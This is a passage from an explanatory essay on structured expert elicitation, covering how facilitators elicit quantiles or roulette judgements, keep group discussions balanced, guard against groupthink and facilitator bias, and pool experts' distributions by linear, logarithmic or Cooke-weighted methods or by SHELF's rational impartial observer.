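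In a group, the facilitator also finds the lowest and highest bounds that anyone has given, tells the experts that all their judgements can stay within these limits, and asks them to reconsider their own ranges. This introduces other people's numbers into an otherwise private round. But because these are the most extreme bounds, they are more likely to make an expert widen her range than narrow it, and experts' ranges are more often too narrow than too wide.

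The facilitator then asks for the median. Suppose the expert says 15%. O'Hagan points out that every number so far has come from her. She may still anchor on her own bounds, but he expects the lower bound to pull her median down about as much as the upper bound pulls it up. This is less convincing for a skewed quantity like this one. The midpoint of her bounds, 3% and 45%, is 24%, so an expert drawn towards the middle of her range would state too high a median. O'Hagan reports no test of whether the two pulls cancel. A facilitator who suspects a problem can ask whether the expert would be indifferent between betting that the share is above 15% and betting that it is below.

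The expert then gives her lower and upper quartiles, 9% and 23%, by dividing the values on each side of the median into two equally likely parts. Neither quartile requires her to judge a small probability, which avoids the difficulty in the taxi exercise. She can check the quartiles by asking whether the truth seems as likely to lie between 9% and 23% as outside that range. If outside seems more likely, the quartiles are too close together.

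SHELF also allows experts to give tertiles, which divide the possible values into three equally likely parts, instead of quartiles. An expert with the same beliefs would put the tertiles at about 11% and 20%. The tertile method follows the same order and guards against the same biases.

Mandel and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether it helps to ask for the bounds before the central estimate, an order they say SHELF and other protocols prescribe. They used a version of the four-step question, with the best estimate either first or last. Some questions tested general knowledge, and others asked participants to guess about each other, such as what percentage had petted a cat in the last three days. The order had no significant effect on the width of the intervals or on how often they contained the truth. After rescaling to 80%, the intervals contained it between 62% and 67% of the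 time. Participants' average confidence was about 75%, already close to 80%, so the rescaling formula can explain very little of that shortfall. In the pooled data from all three experiments, giving the bounds first made best estimates slightly more accurate, but only one of nine separate tests was significant.

The participants were members of the public recruited online, and many answered carelessly or incoherently. The researchers could use answers from 550 of the 1,312 people who completed the study. The participants also answered with sliders that always started at the lowest value, and that starting value could have acted as an anchor. Experts working with a facilitator might respond differently. Even so, the result gives little reason to think that the order alone protects against overconfidence.

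Challenging experts' bounds has somewhat better support. Bojke and colleagues describe a study in which environmental science students became less overconfident about sea level rise after thinking of reasons why their highest and lowest estimates might be wrong, and considering whether they would bet on their ranges. Earlier research had found no benefit from simply telling groups of students to consider why they might be wrong, or from appointing a devil's advocate. The more structured exercises seem to work better, and SHELF's challenge, in which experts imagine a report of a value just outside their range, is closer to these than to a general warning. A facilitator short of time should therefore keep the challenge and shorten something else.

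### Placing counters in bins

SHELF's third method for individual judgements is the roulette method, also known as "chips and bins". The expert gives a plausible range, and the facilitator divides it into about ten equal bins. The expert then places counters in the bins to show how probable each one is. If she puts three counters in one bin and one in the next, she thinks the truth is three times as likely to be in the first. The result looks like a rough probability density, which many people find easier to understand than quartiles.

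The bins themselves can influence the answer, because people who divide probability among categories tend to spread it too evenly, settling somewhere between an equal split and what they believe. This tendency is called the range-frequency compromise. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. Some saw seven categories of cause, while others saw the first three of these and a fourth for all other problems. People with the shorter list gave higher probabilities to the three causes that both groups saw.

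O'Hagan looked for the same effect with a numerical quantity. He showed people on his most recent course how many medals China had won at each previous Summer Olympics, and asked them to divide their probability for the next Games among ranges such as "between 100 and 109". Some participants were given eight ranges, the lowest of which was "less than 60". Others were given nine, because he split the lowest into "between 50 and 59" and "less than 50". Participants gave fewer than 60 medals an average probability of 0.077 when it was a single range and 0.104 when it was split in two.

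O'Hagan says that this small sample "certainly does not prove" the effect, though the difference is in the direction the theory predicts. An equal split across the ranges would give fewer than 60 medals a probability of 1/8 in the eight-range version and 2/9 in the nine-range version. If the figures were right, and people's answers were a weighted average of an equal split and their real belief, the two results would fit a weight of about 28% on the equal split and a real belief of a little under 0.06. The way O'Hagan divided the ranges in the nine-range version would then have been enough to make the stated probability of an unusually bad result for China nearly double the real belief.

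In the roulette method, experts' tendency to spread counters evenly matters most at the ends of the range, where a few counters can noticeably fatten a tail. O'Hagan adds that experts may arrange their counters into a pleasing shape instead of thinking about each probability. SHELF's guidance therefore recommends quartiles or tertiles, although some practitioners still use roulette.

Bojke and colleagues compared the two approaches in an experiment with 72 participants, most of them undergraduates. Participants played a computer game in which they gave pills to simulated patients and saw how many recovered. They then stated their beliefs about the recovery rate, either with chips and bins or by bisection, dividing a range into equally likely parts much as in SHELF's quartile method. The researchers had generated the data, so they could calculate what each participant ought to believe and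 compare that with what the participant said.

Neither method pushed the estimates systematically up or down, but participants adjusted their uncertainty far too little to the strength of the evidence. When the data fixed the recovery rate quite precisely, their distributions were typically about four times as wide as they should have been. When the data were much less informative, the distributions were only about half as wide as they should have been. The exact ratios depend partly on the researchers' assumption, when fitting the curves, that participants' outer bounds marked a 98% interval. O'Hagan's taxi exercise is a reason to doubt that people mean anything so exact.

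Bisection produced wider distributions than chips and bins in the games with precise data, and the two methods were about equal in the others. If bins made people spread their probability too evenly, we would have expected chips and bins to produce the wider distributions. Chips and bins was preferred by 65% of participants and bisection by 32%, while 43% found chips and bins easy and 24% found bisection easy. Students playing a game are not experts, but this comparison is much more direct than the medal exercise, and it does not support SHELF's preference for quartiles.

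Other evidence also favours bins. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010), Haran, Moore and Morewedge divided the whole range of possible outcomes into intervals and asked people for the probability of each one. This worked better than asking for 90% intervals, whatever the width of the range or the number of bins. People who had done it first also considered a wider range of values when they later gave ordinary 90% intervals. Some of the improvement might come from the range-frequency compromise, since spreading probability too evenly offsets the usual tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. But that would not explain why people considered a wider range of values later, when there were no bins. Roulette is a reasonable choice for experts who struggle with quartiles, provided the facilitator asks them to justify the counters in the outermost bins.

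### Quartiles or the 5% and 95% quantiles

Protocols also differ in which quantiles the facilitator asks for. Cooke's method typically uses the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. SHELF uses the median with quartiles or tertiles, and O'Hagan considers it unwise to rely on 5% and 95% judgements to describe an expert's uncertainty.

His objection follows from the evidence on overconfidence. If an expert gives much the same range when asked for 90%, 95% or near certainty, the analyst cannot know which probability to attach to it. Suppose that an expert's ranges from the 5% to the 95% quantile, which should contain the truth 90% of the time, contain it only 68% of the time. A normal distribution fitted to one of these ranges will then have a standard deviation about 40% too small.

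The case for asking for extreme quantiles is that the client often cares most about extreme outcomes, and quartiles leave half of the probability outside them and give little indication of how far it extends. Cooke's method also uses test questions to deal with overconfident experts, which SHELF does not. On twenty test questions, an expert with accurate 5% and 95% quantiles should have about two true answers outside her ranges. If she has eight, the analyst can see that she is overconfident and give her less weight. Extreme quantiles are therefore easier to defend in Cooke's method than in an elicitation without test questions, where nobody would discover the error.

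People may also misjudge quartiles. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Budescu and Du in which 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals were about right, and 50% intervals were too wide. The interval between the quartiles is a 50% interval, so a distribution fitted to it could exaggerate the expert's uncertainty. For many decisions about risk, exaggerating uncertainty is less dangerous than understating it, but it could still lead a client to pay for precautions or further research that she does not need.

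Some projects have chosen something in between. *Health Opportunity Costs* describes an elicitation among clinicians and policy experts who had little time. The researchers asked for 80% intervals because experts are typically less overconfident when giving these. They also asked for the most likely value instead of the median, because experts are generally thought to find it easier to report.

Without test questions, quartiles or tertiles are the better basis for the main part of the distribution. If the decision depends on a tail, the facilitator can ask separately, at the end, how likely the quantity is to fall beyond the value at which the client would act differently, which for the dairy cows might be a share of 40%. Such a probability question can anchor the expert, but by then she has already given five numbers of her own. O'Hagan also accepts probability questions at SHELF's group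 stage because so many values have come up by then. The expert will still find a small probability hard to judge, so a familiar comparison may help, such as asking whether a share above 40% seems more or less likely than throwing a double six (a chance of about 3%).

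## Keeping a group discussion balanced

Once the experts have written down their private judgements, most protocols have them discuss why their numbers differ. An expert can discover that they misread a table, or tell the others about an unpublished survey. But the most senior or most stubborn person can also persuade everyone else to accept a mistake.

A discussion is balanced when an argument's influence depends on its merit, not on who makes it or how often the group hears it. Some experts may still speak for longer than others. If one of five experts on the dairy cows ran the only survey of the region's herds, she will rightly talk the most, because the others will have questions that only she can answer. Experts may also still disagree after a balanced discussion. Two of them may give medians of 10% and 20% because they trust the same survey to different degrees. A group that agrees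 within five minutes may have just followed its first speaker.

A facilitator cannot judge the merit of every argument, since she is not an expert on the quantity being elicited. But she can notice when something other than merit is changing the experts' judgements, and try to stop it.

### Why the experts write before they talk

In SHELF, probabilistic Delphi and IDEA, experts record their own judgements before they learn anyone else's. If the group began by talking, the first figure mentioned could anchor everyone else's judgements. A junior expert who would have written 25% might hear a professor say 10% and move towards his figure without realising that she had disagreed with him.

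When the facilitator reveals the experts' first judgements, wide gaps between them indicate where the group should spend its time and which experts ought to have something to say. The facilitator can also compare the group's later conclusions with these first judgements.

The drawback of writing answers down before a discussion is that people become attached to them. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a study in which 76 people predicted 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as sea temperature and the density of coral-eating starfish. After seeing and discussing each other's answers, participants typically changed their best estimate on only three of the 13 questions whose outcome became known. The researchers concluded that people anchored strongly on their own first answers. This is probably still less harmful than if the experts had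 never reasoned through the questions themselves.

### What can unbalance a discussion

O'Hagan gives facilitators a short checklist in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*:

- Let the discussion continue while it is developing ideas, but don't let experts keep repeating the same arguments.
- Make sure the group hears and properly considers every opinion, if necessary by bringing in quiet experts and cutting short talkative ones.
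- Don't let anyone argue aggressively.
- Listen for the strength of competing arguments, and remember that an argument is no more valid because two people make it.
- Summarise the main points of agreement and dispute before moving on, perhaps on a whiteboard, and have the experts confirm that the summary is fair.

To apply the checklist, a facilitator has to recognise problems as they arise. A dominant speaker is usually the easiest to spot. He answers questions the facilitator put to other people, and the group keeps returning to his estimate. She can write his argument on the whiteboard, so that he has less reason to repeat it, and then ask somebody else what evidence would count against it. He may well be right, so she should limit his speaking time without dismissing his argument.

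Dominant speakers often sound certain, but certainty is a poor guide to accuracy. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues found no reliable relationship between a person's average confidence and average accuracy when forecasting geopolitical events. They measured confidence by how narrow a range each person gave.

Deference to seniority is harder to see, because a junior expert who defers looks just like one who agrees. The clue is that she changes her estimate without giving a reason. If she privately wrote 25%, but says after a professor has spoken that 10% sounds about right, the facilitator should ask what changed her mind. She may have a good reason. It also helps to ask the most senior person to speak last.

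Seniority seems to deserve little weight. In the Great Barrier Reef study, neither years of experience nor participants' ratings of their own expertise had any important correlation with accuracy. Reputation may also be a poor guide. Participants named 85 men and 37 women as experts, but the men who took part were more overconfident than the women. The men's 80% ranges contained the truth 61% of the time and the women's 81%, although the women's ranges were also wider. This is a single sample, and the imbalance in nominations may partly reflect the numbers of men and women in the field, which the researchers did not know.

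Several like-minded experts can dominate a group even if none of them would do so alone. They might come from the same laboratory, support one another's points and cite the same report. The facilitator can ask each of them what evidence they based their figure on. If three experts rely on the same survey, she lists that survey only once on the whiteboard. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they used three separate sources, and the group should know when this is the case.

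Repetition has a similar effect, even from one person, because a claim the group has heard four times can start to feel established. The facilitator can point to the whiteboard and ask whether anyone has something to add. O'Hagan says a discussion may run for hours, so length alone is no reason to stop it.

A silent expert may agree, have nothing to add, or have given up trying to speak. Her first judgement helps to show which. If her median was far from everyone else's, she probably has a reason that the group has not heard. O'Hagan finds it harder to involve everyone by video than in person. In *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues describe in-person workshops they ran for the Australian Department of Defence. They felt that the discussions were more engaged than in remote elicitations, but that different personalities were harder to manage.

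### Drawing out a quiet expert

Suppose five experts are discussing the dairy cows. Four have medians between 9% and 14%, and rely mainly on a regional survey in which 11% of the cows tested positive. The fifth, Ruth, works in the laboratory that runs the test. Her median is 24%, and she has said nothing for twenty minutes.

The facilitator says, "The medians run from 9% to 24%, and I'd like to hear the reasoning at both ends. Ruth, could you start with the upper end?" Ruth replies that the test misses many recent infections. The facilitator asks what she bases that on, and Ruth describes forty cows that tested negative and then positive six months later. Tom, whose median is 9%, objects that those cows could have caught the disease between the two tests.

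"So the test may have missed infections that were already there," the facilitator says, "or the cows may have been healthy the first time. Have I put that fairly? What would help us tell which it was?" Ruth says the farm had brought in no new animals, which makes later infection less likely but does not rule it out. The facilitator writes down both explanations and the fact about the farm, then asks Tom to explain his median.

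The facilitator doesn't reveal whether she believes Ruth. Saying "That's a very important point" would have been kinder, but it would also have signalled to the others which way to move their numbers. Because she asks for the reasoning at both ends of the range, Ruth does not have to defend herself as the odd one out. The discussion would be just as balanced if Tom and the others heard Ruth's argument and still rejected it.

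The facilitator of the Great Barrier Reef study took the same approach in writing, telling one group, "I'd like to hear from people at the lower and higher ends". She weakened this request slightly by first praising the comments so far, though she praised them all equally.

### When a group becomes too sure

Groupthink is a group's tendency to discuss only ideas that all its members will find broadly acceptable. In elicitation, O'Hagan uses the word for a group that becomes overconfident by seeking consensus. It is difficult to spot during the discussion because everything seems to be going well. The experts are polite, build on each other's points, and soon settle on a number.

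The facilitator can look for it by comparing the group's judgements with the private ones. Suppose four experts on the dairy cows privately gave these quartiles:

| Expert | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| B | 8% | 12% | 17% |
| C | 13% | 18% | 24% |
| D | 22% | 30% | 38% |

After an hour they propose group quartiles of 13% and 17%, meaning they now see an even chance that the true share lies between those values. In private, each of them had given that range a probability of less than a quarter. For example, Expert A put only a quarter of her probability above 12%, and Expert D put only a quarter of his below 22%. A simple average of their four distributions would have quartiles of roughly 9% and 25%. The group has settled near the middle of its disagreement and treated that middle as well established.

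A narrower distribution can be justified, however. If two experts share independent evidence of equal strength, each expert's standard deviation should fall by about 30% (assuming normal distributions and little other knowledge). But if both relied on the same survey, sharing it should not make them more certain. The facilitator therefore asks what the group has learned that makes 8% and 30% so much less plausible than they seemed an hour ago. If there is a reason, such as Expert D discovering that his figure came from a region with far more disease, she records it. If nobody can give a reason, she asks the experts to reconsider how certain they are.

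This check works only when the experts disagreed at first. If all four had relied on the same faulty survey, their private ranges would already have been narrow and close together, and comparing the rounds would not expose the error. The facilitator is more likely to catch it by asking where each figure came from.

### Discussing without having to agree

Groupthink arises partly because the group has to agree. The IDEA protocol keeps the discussion but drops that requirement. After the private first round, the facilitator shows the experts the whole group's estimates, and they discuss the differences in person, by email or on a website. Each expert then gives a second estimate, which is anonymous as well as private, and a formula, often a simple average, combines these estimates. People using the result can also see how much the experts still disagree.

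Hanea and colleagues explain that people in a face-to-face discussion often have to reveal which estimate is theirs, which exposes them to pressure from dominant colleagues. Making the second estimate anonymous relieves much of that pressure. An expert can agree with a dominant colleague aloud and still write down her own number, or accept a rival's argument without conceding in public. But she can just as easily ignore a decisive argument, because nobody will ask her to justify her second estimate.

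The Great Barrier Reef study shows how simple the discussion can be. The researchers divided participants at random into eight groups and sent each group a graph of its members' anonymous answers. For ten days, participants emailed comments to the facilitator, who circulated them daily. One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count, on average, in a two-minute survey of a particular reef. The true figure was 0.14, and one participant corrected an answer of 60 to 0.6 after seeing the other answers.

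Experts can misunderstand a question, which is a good reason for them to talk even when a formula will combine their answers. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* reports that misunderstandings can cause major discrepancies between experts, who may even answer on different scales. If one expert answers 60, meaning 60%, and the others answer in fractions, the average will be badly wrong, and the formula can't detect the error.

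IDEA has since spread well beyond environmental science. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* uses it to judge whether published social science findings would hold up in a repeat study. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the risk that attackers will use AI in cyberattacks. Its models break this risk down into the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success at each step and the damage done. Experts estimate how these figures would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.

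The experts have many parameters to judge, since each figure needs a separate estimate for each level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues therefore focus the discussion on the parameters where the experts disagree most and on any trends in the combined results. To find these, the organisers first ask each expert to make independent estimates and write a reason for every one. At this stage they combine the estimates using the median, so that one extreme answer has little effect. They then invite all the experts to the discussion, and give them a summary before they estimate again. Nobody has to agree with the group or change an estimate, and the experts can comment on the final results.

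Focusing discussion on disagreements is a sensible use of scarce time, but points of agreement then get less scrutiny. If every expert puts the chance of success at one step near 70% because they have all read the same industry report, the group may never discuss it. An organiser who reads the experts' written reasons can notice the shared source and add that step to the agenda, especially if the overall risk depends heavily on it.

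### Whether discussion makes experts more accurate

In the Great Barrier Reef study, 58 of the 76 people who gave first estimates stayed for the second round, and 44 of these changed at least one best estimate. Of those 44, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' averages improved less. Six of the eight groups became more accurate, but only about half of the changes in group averages were improvements. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% afterwards. The ranges typically did not narrow, so there was little sign of groupthink.

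Hanea and colleagues had many more questions to work with. Their data come from a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, in which 150 of their participants answered 155 questions over four years. The questions asked whether particular events would happen, for example whether Turkey would release an imprisoned Kurdish leader by a certain date. Participants worked in groups of about ten and used IDEA. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

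2 · (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who gives a probability of 0.8 to an event that then happens scores 0.08.

Most participants had better average scores after discussion. Those who commented more, and who shared and read more background material, also tended to score better. Taking part may have helped them, or keen participants may have been better forecasters anyway. Participants also became more confident after discussion, although the more active ones were not reliably more confident than the rest. The researchers suspect that people narrowed their ranges because they had seen other people's, not because of the arguments. If that is right, a facilitator should be wary of displaying the group's ranges without the reasons behind them.

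At the Australian defence workshops, experts estimated how many aircraft of a new type the country would lose in service. They also answered 14 test questions with known answers. Before the discussion, a typical expert's 90% ranges contained only five of the 14 answers. Afterwards, eight of the nine experts whose answers the researchers scored had improved, and their ranges typically contained two or three more answers. The ranges from an equally weighted combination of the nine experts' judgements contained 13 of the 14 answers both before and after the discussion.

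The way the workshops ran may partly explain the improvement among individuals. Twenty experts took part in the second round, but the researchers scored only nine because the other eleven had looked up or already knew at least one of the answers. Those eleven were still in the room, and although the organisers asked people who had looked up an answer to stay quiet while the group discussed that question, a hint could have slipped out. The organisers also changed some confusing questions from ratios to plain numbers between rounds, which could have improved the answers without any discussion.

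None of these studies had a comparison group that revised its estimates without discussing them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from thinking about the question twice. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning experts to revise alone, after seeing the group's numbers, or after both seeing and discussing them.

Discussion could also make a group's average worse even while it improves individual estimates. Averaging works because different people's errors partly cancel, and people who have talked to each other may start making the same errors. If each of n experts has an error with variance σ², and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, the variance of the average's error is

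σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If ten experts' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the error of their average has a variance of 0.28σ², where σ² is the variance of each expert's own error. If discussion raised the correlation to 0.3, the variance of the average's error would be 0.37σ². σ² would then have to fall by about a quarter for the average to be as accurate as before.

In practice, the benefit of discussion seems to outweigh the cost. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* examines this trade-off using geopolitical forecasts, and concludes that the loss of independence was fairly small and that better group accuracy made up for it. Together, the results suggest that discussion improves individual experts' judgements more than it improves the average of a fairly large group. It is probably most valuable when there are only three or four experts,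 or when they might misread the question.

### Whether the facilitator is a source of bias

A facilitator decides who speaks next, which remarks go on the whiteboard and when the group has heard enough. Any of these decisions could favour one side. O'Hagan's checklist also includes gauging how strong the competing arguments are. If the facilitator finds one side more convincing, she may give it a little more time without noticing. An organiser usually runs an elicitation only once, so nobody learns what the same experts would have concluded with a different facilitator.

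Griffith, Fuller and Northcraft (1998), in *Facilitator influence in group support systems*, describe a paradox in which a facilitator has to influence a group to help it, but that influence changes the outcome. They wrote about meetings in which groups use software to make decisions, but the argument applies equally to elicitation. They doubt that strict impartiality is realistic, since facilitators may have their own agendas or bias a group unintentionally. They suggest that groups acknowledge the problem openly, and that facilitators have training and standards.

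Experts can question what the organisers show them, as a small test by Murray and colleagues illustrates. The team altered three of its own estimates about a cyberattack, rewrote the reasons to match, and asked an expert to review them. It raised one estimate, the chance that attackers could run their code on a victim's computers, from 50% to 85%. The expert thought this a little high and suggested 60%. The expert's other two comments also favoured moving back towards the original estimates, though one was only that a figure raised from 70% to 90% felt "a little high". The test involved a single expert, whom the team had warned to expect false values. Experts in an ordinary discussion get no such warning, and a facilitator's bias would be much harder to spot than a false number.

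One way to limit the facilitator's influence is to give her a script with neutral wording, so that she asks for the reasoning behind high and low estimates in the same way. SHELF's slides and templates partly serve this purpose. But a script cannot specify when to interrupt someone or whose raised hand to notice first.

The written record is another check, but it is less useful for detecting what she left out. If she never asked Ruth about the test, the record would show four experts in agreement, with no sign that anything was missing.

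A second facilitator could notice an omission like that during the discussion. At the defence workshops, one facilitator led the discussion while another wrote down what the experts said, which also produced a list of more than 207 factors that might affect aircraft losses. The person keeping the record could also watch the lead facilitator and mention during a break that nobody has asked Ruth anything for half an hour. This would add little work where a project already has a recorder, but the recorder would need to feel free to criticise the person in charge.

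Anonymous second estimates are probably the best protection against a facilitator steering the discussion, because experts who think this has happened can disregard the discussion when they write their final numbers. But they can only use the arguments they have heard. In the Great Barrier Reef study, every comment reached the groups through one facilitator, so anonymity would not have helped if she had summarised some comments badly.

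Doing without a facilitator would not remove the bias, because somebody would still decide when to move on. That person would probably be the dominant speaker, who has an opinion about the answer and no script to follow. Keeping the experts apart avoids bias from either a facilitator or a dominant speaker, but it also prevents the experts from correcting one another.

Researchers could measure the facilitator's influence fairly easily. The Great Barrier Reef study had eight randomly formed groups answering the same questions. If four facilitators had each led two groups, the researchers could have checked whether groups with the same facilitator gave more similar answers than groups with different ones. On a smaller scale, an important project with enough experts could divide them into two groups with different facilitators. If the groups reached very different answers, the client would at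 least know not to rely heavily on either.

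## Agreeing on one distribution for the group

After the discussion, each expert still has a separate distribution, but the client's model usually needs only one. A formula can combine the distributions, or the experts can agree on a single set of judgements. In both cases, O'Hagan thinks we should ask of the result, "Whose probability distribution is this?" He asks because a probability in elicitation measures a person's degree of belief, and it is hard to say what a distribution means if nobody believes it.

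The group's distribution can be interpreted in three ways. It may be the output of a formula and represent nobody's belief. It may be the belief of the group. Or it may be what a rational impartial observer (RIO) would believe after hearing everything the experts had to say. Experts in a SHELF workshop have to work out this imaginary observer's probabilities instead of stating their own.

French (2024), in *Whose Judgement?*, argues that the person whose beliefs the distribution should represent may differ between a statistical analysis, a risk analysis and a decision analysis. A company director deciding whether to launch a product can listen to the experts and then use her own beliefs, as SRI's clients could. A food safety agency that publishes a risk assessment has many readers with opposing interests, and no single reader's beliefs would satisfy the rest.

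### Averaging the experts' distributions

The simplest formula is the linear pool, a weighted average of the experts' probability densities:

f(x) = w₁·f₁(x) + w₂·f₂(x) + … + wₙ·fₙ(x)

Here f₁ to fₙ are the densities of the n experts, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. If the weights are equal, each is 1/n. The pooled probability of any event is likewise the weighted average of the probabilities the experts gave it.

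Suppose two experts judge the share of dairy cows that carry the disease. Both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, but Expert A's is centred on 10% and Expert B's on 30%. Expert A sees almost no chance that the share is above 25%, while Expert B puts that chance at 95%. With equal weights, the pooled chance is about 48%. If Expert B's weight were 0.2, the pooled chance would be 19%.

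The equally weighted pool has two humps, one at each expert's centre, with only about 5% of its probability between 15% and 25%. Its mean is 20%, a value that both experts consider very unlikely. The pool accurately shows their disagreement, but it would be a strange distribution for one person to hold unless the disagreement came down to a yes-or-no question. For example, if the share must be near 10% when the standard test works and near 30% when it doesn't, someone unsure whether the test works should have a distribution with two humps.

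A logarithmic pool takes a weighted geometric mean of the densities and rescales it so that the total probability is 1. With equal weights, the same two experts would produce a normal distribution centred on 20%, again with a standard deviation of 3 points. This puts about 90% of the probability between 15% and 25%, where each expert put about 5%. If one expert gives a value zero density, the pooled density there is also zero, so one person can rule out a value that everyone else considers likely. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, chose linear pooling to avoid these problems.

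When new data arrive, an analyst using linear pooling could update the pooled distribution, or update each expert's distribution and then pool them. Oakley, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Outcomes*, point out that the two methods can give different answers, with no obvious reason to prefer either. Suppose the true share of infected cows is either 10% or 40%. One expert gives a probability of 0.2 that it is 40%, and the other gives 0.8. A vet then accurately tests a randomly chosen cow and finds that it is infected, which is four times as likely if the share is 40% as if it is 10%. Averaging the experts' probabilities first gives 0.5, which the test result raises to 0.8. If the experts update first, their probabilities become 0.5 and 0.94, which average 0.72.

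The answers differ because updating the pool also gives more weight to the expert who found the infected cow less surprising. A person with one coherent set of beliefs would not face this choice. More generally, according to *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, French showed in 1985 that no fixed pooling rule can satisfy two reasonable consistency requirements at once.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

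Equal weighting gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Roger Cooke's classical model instead sets the weights by testing the experts on "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers know but the experts do not. It gives more weight to experts whose stated probabilities match how often they are right, which Cooke calls calibration, and to those whose distributions are narrow enough to be informative.

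Suppose the experts give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each of N seed questions. These three values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and the shares that an expert's answers produce s₁ to s₄. The mismatch between them is

D = s₁·ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂·ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃·ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄·ln(s₄/p₄)

where an empty range adds nothing. The calibration score is the approximate probability that an expert with accurate quantiles would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst finds it by comparing 2·N·D with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

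With 20 questions, an accurate expert's four ranges would contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers on average. An expert whose ranges contain 1, 10, 8 and 1 has a calibration score of about 0.97, while an overconfident expert with 4, 6, 6 and 4 scores about 0.006.

The informativeness score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a flat background distribution that the analyst chooses. The analyst multiplies the calibration and informativeness scores to get each expert's weight, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Calibration usually affects the weights much more than informativeness does. Even if the overconfident expert in the example were twice as informative as the other, and the cut-off did not exclude her, she would get only about 1% of the weight.

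This method is attractive because the client does not have to guess which experts are good at judging uncertainty. Cooke also designed the scoring so that, in the long run, experts can expect the best score only by stating what they believe. The experts do not have to persuade each other, so a shy expert with accurate quantiles can get most of the weight.

The quality of the weights depends on the seed questions. These should resemble the quantity of interest, which is difficult if that quantity concerns something new. They also have to be hard enough to reveal differences between the experts. Oakley and colleagues describe a survey by Willigers and colleagues on long-term survival, which used ten seed questions that the researchers expected disease specialists to be able to answer. The experts generally answered them accurately. Such questions test knowledge of the field, but show much less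 about how well experts judge what they don't know.

The formula also gives each expert a single weight for all quantities, even if she has excellent evidence about one and none about another. O'Hagan's more basic objection, that the pooled distribution is nobody's belief, seems less serious in practice. A client who is impressed by the experts' scores can adopt the distribution as her own, much as people adopt a weather forecast without asking who believes it.

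### The argument for RIO

In SHELF, the experts try to agree on what RIO would believe. O'Hagan's case for this in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* runs roughly as follows:

1. The client wants a distribution that expresses uncertainty about the quantity, so it should be possible to read it as some person's belief.
2. Experts still have different beliefs after a discussion, so the group has no single belief to report.
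3. What the client wants from a panel is, in effect, the view of a rational person with no stake in the answer who has taken in all the experts' knowledge and reasoning.
4. The experts themselves are best able to judge which arguments such a person would find persuasive.

If all this is right, the experts should agree on that person's probabilities and leave their own beliefs as they are.

Defenders of Cooke's method can deny that the distribution must be readable as a belief, and care only whether its probabilities turn out to be accurate. They would find it much harder to deny that experts go on disagreeing, and pressing the experts to say they agree would make the result less honest. French argues that whether the client wants an impartial outsider's view depends on the purpose. Such a view suits a public agency better than it suits our company director, who may know things about her business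 that the panel does not.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that experts are the best judges of how RIO would react. They understand the arguments better than anyone else, but they are not impartial about them. An expert who finds her own argument convincing will probably expect RIO to be convinced too. The facilitator tries to counter this by explaining that RIO would see merit in every expert's opinion and would not completely agree with any. That helps when several positions are reasonable, but it could also lead the group to give weight to a bad argument that RIO ought to dismiss.

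O'Hagan reports that, in his experience, experts thinking as RIO have always agreed on a distribution. This is good evidence that thinking as RIO makes agreement possible. An expert can accept that an outsider would give some weight to a rival's survey without accepting the survey herself. But the experts would be just as likely to agree every time if they were compromising between their own views.

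### Three objections to RIO

RIO doesn't exist, so nobody can check whether the experts have described RIO's beliefs correctly. There may be no correct description, because two rational and impartial people could hear the same discussion and reach different conclusions. A second panel might therefore attribute quite different beliefs to RIO without making a mistake.

Courts face a similar difficulty when they ask what a reasonable person would have done. Imagining RIO's view is still useful because it rules out some answers, such as one that ignores a good survey because it came from a rival laboratory. We should think of a RIO distribution as one of several defensible summaries of the discussion. A reader who has the written record can also adopt RIO's viewpoint and judge whether the numbers follow from the arguments.

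More worryingly, the experts may bargain. If one wants a median of 10% and another wants 30%, they may settle on 20% because time is short. The agreed figure alone doesn't show how they reached it. Teaching slides from the University of Bristol (2013) distinguish a rational consensus based on evidence from a political compromise and from a census of scientists' views. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) names forced consensus as a bias that affects groups.

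SHELF's main defence against negotiation is to ask the group a different type of question from the one the experts answered in private. Experts who gave medians in private are likely to look at them and negotiate if the facilitator then asks for RIO's median. O'Hagan therefore recommends asking the group for probabilities instead. The facilitator names three values of the quantity, and the experts agree on the probability RIO would give to the quantity being above or below each one.

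She chooses the lowest value so that she expects the experts to give a probability of 0.2 to 0.3 below it, and the highest so that she expects 0.2 to 0.3 above it. For the middle value she aims for a probability of about 0.4 or 0.6. She avoids a value where the answer might be 0.5, since experts may find 0.5 easy to give without thought. Oakley and colleagues suggest that she can find suitable values from a linear pool of the private judgements.

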